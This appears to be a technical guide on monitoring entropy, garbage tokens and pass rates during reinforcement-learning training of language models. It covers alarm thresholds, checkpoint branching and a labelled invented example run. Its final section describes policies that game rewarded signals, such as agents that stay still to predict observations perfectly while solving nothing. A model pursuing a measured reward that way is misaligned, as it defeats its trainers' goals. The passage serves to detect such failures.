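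These figures measure only arithmetic. Generation is slower per token than scoring, so the probe rollouts will probably take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. A trial round before the run would measure that share. The full distributions for 128 rollouts would fill about 78 gigabytes at two bytes per probability, so the code should compute its statistics while the distributions are in memory and store only the results.

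The list of junk tokens should contain only tokens that are wrong in any context, such as reserved tokens, so it will miss real words that appear in the wrong place.

Signals that take little compute should be logged at every step, because a run can fail within a few steps. In one run in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), average rewards looked healthy for the first five steps, and the evaluation reward collapsed at step 7. The paper recommends logging each kind of structural failure separately, such as a tool call with the wrong function name. An alarm set at a 10% rate for one such failure would have fired at step 6. That is only one step of warning, and the threshold was chosen after the fact, but checking every ten steps would have given no warning at all.

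In a later part of the same series, von Csefalvay (2026) treats the standard deviation of rewards within groups as the most important signal for GRPO and gives an example with a warning threshold of 0.05. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight in which one result differs from the rest has a standard deviation of 0.33, the smallest possible above zero. An average below 0.05 therefore means that at least 85% of groups have identical rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from.

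### Setting the alarms

An alarm should usually fire only after a signal has stayed beyond its limit for several steps. If the limit is two standard deviations above the baseline, a healthy signal will exceed it by chance about 23 times in 1,000 steps. Requiring three steps in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm in 85 runs of 1,000 steps if the steps were independent. Neighbouring steps usually have similar values, so the real rate will be higher, and the engineer should check how often the rule would have fired during earlier healthy runs.

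If an alarm is delayed by ten steps, a leak that doubles every ten steps will double again before the alarm sounds. Failures that should almost never happen, such as a sudden rise in malformed tool calls, should trigger an alarm immediately.

Requiring two signals also reduces false alarms. The best evidence comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), in which Wang rewarded agents for predicting their next observation. Many learned to stay where nothing changed, which made their predictions perfect but reduced their success rate to zero. Wang's alarm fires only if entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

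Wang set the thresholds using four failed runs and tested them on other runs. The alarm fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before three new collapses, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 36%. The collapses were low-entropy failures, so the thresholds don't carry over to a rise in entropy, but the advantage of combining signals may. In another of Wang's runs, entropy fell to 0.04 just before success rose from 28% to 59%, and an alarm based on low entropy alone could have stopped the run before it improved.

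The two signals should have different weaknesses. Entropy and average log-probability carry the same information, so they count as one signal. New notation can trigger a false alarm in a lexical check, and a newly learned format can do the same in a reference score, but a stray token should trigger both. If two unrelated signals each give a false alarm in 10% of healthy runs and catch 80% of failures, requiring both reduces false alarms to 1% but catches only 64% of failures. A sensible compromise is to investigate when one signal crosses its limit and to change the run when a second one confirms the problem.

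Limits should also differ by task. If code makes up a tenth of the tokens and its garbage rate rises from 10 to 60 per million, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 15.

Correct and incorrect rollouts need separate limits as well. The garbage limit should be stricter for correct rollouts, because training reinforces whatever they contain. The entropy limit for incorrect rollouts should be looser, because they tend to have higher entropy anyway.

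Entropy among incorrect rollouts can rise just because the policy improves. Suppose failed rollouts average 0.2 nats on easy problems and 0.4 on hard ones, and half the failures are on easy problems. The overall average is 0.3. Once the policy solves all the easy problems, only failures on hard problems remain, and the average rises to 0.4. A monitor can avoid this effect by comparing the same probe problems at both checkpoints and using only those with enough failures at each.

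Each extra limit is another chance for a false alarm, and five signals, four tasks and two outcomes already make 40 limits.

### Reading the signals together

| Reading | What the signals show | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More correct strategies | Upper entropy percentiles rise and the median stays level. Equal numbers of correct solutions form more clusters, and pass@1 holds or rises. | Continue |
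| Tail leakage | Junk probability and garbage tokens increase, spread over many different tokens. The median and tail mass may follow. | Restrict the bonus to the nucleus or reduce it |
| Many different wrong answers | Entropy among wrong answers rises without more correct strategies. Pass@1 is flat or falling, though guessing may raise pass@k. | Branch with a lower bonus, then test weaker penalties on wrong answers |
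| Variety that ignores the prompt | Traces fit other prompts almost as well as their own. Tokens and format can look normal. | Train on prompts with clear differences in reward |
| Harmless variation that earns the bonus | Token entropy rises, but pass@1, garbage and strategy counts stay level. | Reduce the bonus, or continue and watch |
| Changed data or settings | Entropy jumps at one step on training prompts but not on the probe set. | Continue and record a new baseline for training prompts |

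The engineer should start with the last row. A setting that changes the updates, such as the learning rate, can affect the policy later in the run, so a level probe set at the first evaluation can't be relied on after that.

A rise in entropy can have more than one cause at once. A policy may find new strategies while also moving probability into the tail of its distribution, and its pass@1 may rise for a time because the first effect is larger. The movement into the tail still needs attention because it can grow.

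In agent training, if the share of valid tool calls falls as entropy rises and the run has no entropy bonus, the cause is more likely to be an entropy eruption than anything in the table.

### Branching from a checkpoint

A controlled comparison can test whether the suspected cause produced the rise in entropy. The engineer copies a checkpoint from before the rise, including the optimiser's state, and trains it on the same prompts in the same order with one setting changed. The original run is the control.

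Suppose the changed setting is a lower entropy bonus.

| Lower-bonus branch compared with the control | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Lower entropy, higher accuracy, as many strategies | The bonus was adding noise |
| Lower entropy, lower accuracy, fewer strategies | The bonus was supporting exploration |
| Lower entropy, same accuracy, as many strategies | The extra variation was harmless |
| Entropy just as high | Something else is raising it |

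With 32 rollouts on each of 100 probe problems, the sampling error of the difference in pass@1 is at most 1.25 percentage points. Training is also random. Two of Wang's 8-billion-parameter runs used the same recipe, data and budget but different random seeds, and one ended at 0% success and the other at 72%. If the gap between branches is small, both therefore need to be repeated with another seed. One 50-step branch adds about 5% to the compute of a 1,000-step run, and repeating both branches adds another 10%.

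Accuracy may take more than 50 steps to respond, so the engineer should also compare which groups in each branch contain rollouts with different rewards. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* subtracts the number of groups a method loses from the number it rescues. If 6 of 128 groups have reward differences only in the lower-bonus branch and 14 only in the control, the bonus was giving the policy a net eight more groups to learn from. The engineer should count malformed rollouts separately, because one method in that paper produced more of them than GRPO even though its share of incorrect rollouts hardly changed.

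A branch with a lower sampling temperature is harder to interpret. In the SCOPE-RL experiments, entropy kept falling under ordinary GRPO at every temperature Wang and colleagues tried. But adding correct responses sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, while adding wrong ones lowered it faster, and at a low temperature both effects reversed. Because the effects of correct and wrong responses can offset each other, temperature may matter even when the entropy curve doesn't change. Comparing the branches on the probe set also requires sampling both at the same temperature, since a lower temperature alone makes the answers look cleaner.

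Lowering the bonus can also have no effect if the team has added it to the reward. Suppose four rollouts all fail and receive bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Cutting every bonus to a tenth leaves these advantages unchanged. Wang's prediction reward had this problem, and runs with coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all collapsed. In this case, the branch should remove the bonus or add it to the objective after normalisation, as is done with a standard entropy bonus.

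### Choosing a response

The run can **continue** if pass@1 has not fallen and the added variation is useful or harmless. A benign entropy alarm justifies resetting the entropy baseline, but the garbage baseline should stay the same.

**Reducing the bonus** makes sense if a leak is just beginning or the extra variation isn't helping. Halving the coefficient may not be enough, because the coefficient that broke Jiang and colleagues' run was five times the one that didn't. A branch at a fifth of the current value is a reasonable first test.

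**Restrict the bonus to the nucleus** if the policy is finding useful strategies but also leaking probability. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, does this and also limits the bonus to high-entropy positions. In place of an open-ended reward for entropy, it penalises the squared distance from an anchor, which is the entropy measured at the first step:

penalty = (entropy − anchor)²

The full SIREN method averaged 46.1 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2 for training without an entropy term. It scored 43.1 without the nucleus restriction and only 30.6 without the anchor. Without the anchor, entropy rose too far even at a coefficient of 0.0001, so restricting the bonus to the nucleus is not enough by itself. This may be because SIREN uses the policy's own nucleus, in which case a frozen one would be safer.

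**Rolling back** is the right response if pass@1 has fallen or training has begun to reinforce garbage in correct responses. The checkpoint should be from before the first signal moved, which may be well before the alarm. Unless something about the run also changes, it is likely to fail again.

Acting late may not work. Wang restarted training from a checkpoint 70 steps into a collapse, without the normalisation that had caused it, and success stayed at zero in all 11 evaluations. In another run, Wang withdrew the prediction reward while the agent was still improving, and the agent finished at 40.1% success. Entropy rose again after the collapses at all three model sizes, so its return to a normal level is not evidence of recovery.

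The run should **stop** if it fails again after a rollback and a tested change, or if the checker is faulty. More training with a faulty checker only teaches the policy to exploit the checker's errors.

### An invented run

This example run and its numbers are invented. A team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an entropy bonus and the batch size assumed above. The team also started a branch from the step-350 checkpoint, and the table compares it with the original run at step 420.

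| Probe-set measure | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 380 | Step 420, original | Step 420, branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (nats) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropy among wrong answers (nats) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Garbage tokens per million | 5 | 5 | 14 | 145 | 6 |
| Pass@1 (%) | 42.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
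| Pass@8 (%) | 72 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 77 |

Entropy had a baseline of 0.20 nats with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the team set an alarm to go off if entropy stayed above 0.22 nats for ten steps. It went off at step 240. Entropy had also risen on the probe set, which ruled out a change in the training prompts as the cause. By step 300, the policy was using more strategies and solving more problems, and the amount of garbage output was unchanged. The team continued the run and set a new entropy baseline of 0.26 nats.

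At step 379, the lexical check flags more than 20 tokens for the third step in a row, compared with a baseline of 10 per step. The team scores the flagged responses under the reference model and finds that most of the flagged tokens have a surprise above 15 nats, so new notation can't explain them. Two signals now indicate that probability is leaking, although pass@1 is still at its highest value so far. The leak has added less than 0.001 nats to average entropy, which is far too little to see on a chart.

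The team goes back to step 350, when garbage was still near its baseline, and starts a branch that restricts the bonus to a frozen nucleus and holds entropy near 0.26. The original run continues as the control. By step 420, a quarter of the control's responses contain a stray token, and its pass@1 is 5.7 points below the branch's, more than four times the sampling error. The team stops the original run and continues with the branch, which has kept the new strategies without the rise in garbage.

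In this example, the larger rise in entropy was useful and the smaller one was harmful. A team that watched only average entropy might have stopped the run at step 240 and then missed the leak at step 380.

### Keeping a monitor out of the objective

The branch's entropy now stays near 0.26 because its objective rewards that value, so a level entropy curve is no longer evidence that the policy is healthy. If a new leak added 0.02 nats, the controller would push entropy down elsewhere, perhaps at the positions where the policy chooses between methods. The average would stay at 0.26 while noise replaced exploration. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, several methods kept entropy moderate but performed much worse than the paper's own method.

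The same problem affects any signal that training rewards directly, because the policy can improve the measurement without improving what the engineer wanted to measure. Wang's collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly and looked well behaved. At the smallest model size, only 0.5% of the collapsed agent's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for a healthy agent. But it visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6, and solved none of the tasks. The failure was visible in the number of locations visited, which was not part of the reward.

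A signal in the training objective can still give a credible warning when it gets worse, because training pushes it to improve. For the same reason, an improvement in that signal is much weaker evidence. *The Illusion of Diversity* adds effective entropy to its objective, so a rise in effective entropy would be weak evidence that the method worked. The paper's strategy clusters are better evidence because the policy received no reward for them.

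Pressure can also come from the engineer's choices. If a team tries ten bonus coefficients and keeps the one with the fewest flagged tokens, it may have chosen a policy whose garbage the lexical check misses. Choosing the checkpoint with the best probe score has a similar effect, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

The team should therefore keep at least one signal out of both the objective and routine decisions. A practical choice is a second set of 200 held-out problems with an independently written checker, used only before a major decision and at the end of the run. Someone should also read about 20 randomly chosen responses each time, since no automatic signal covers every kind of failure. If scores look healthy on the main probe set but have clearly got worse on the reserved set, the team should pause the run until it knows why.
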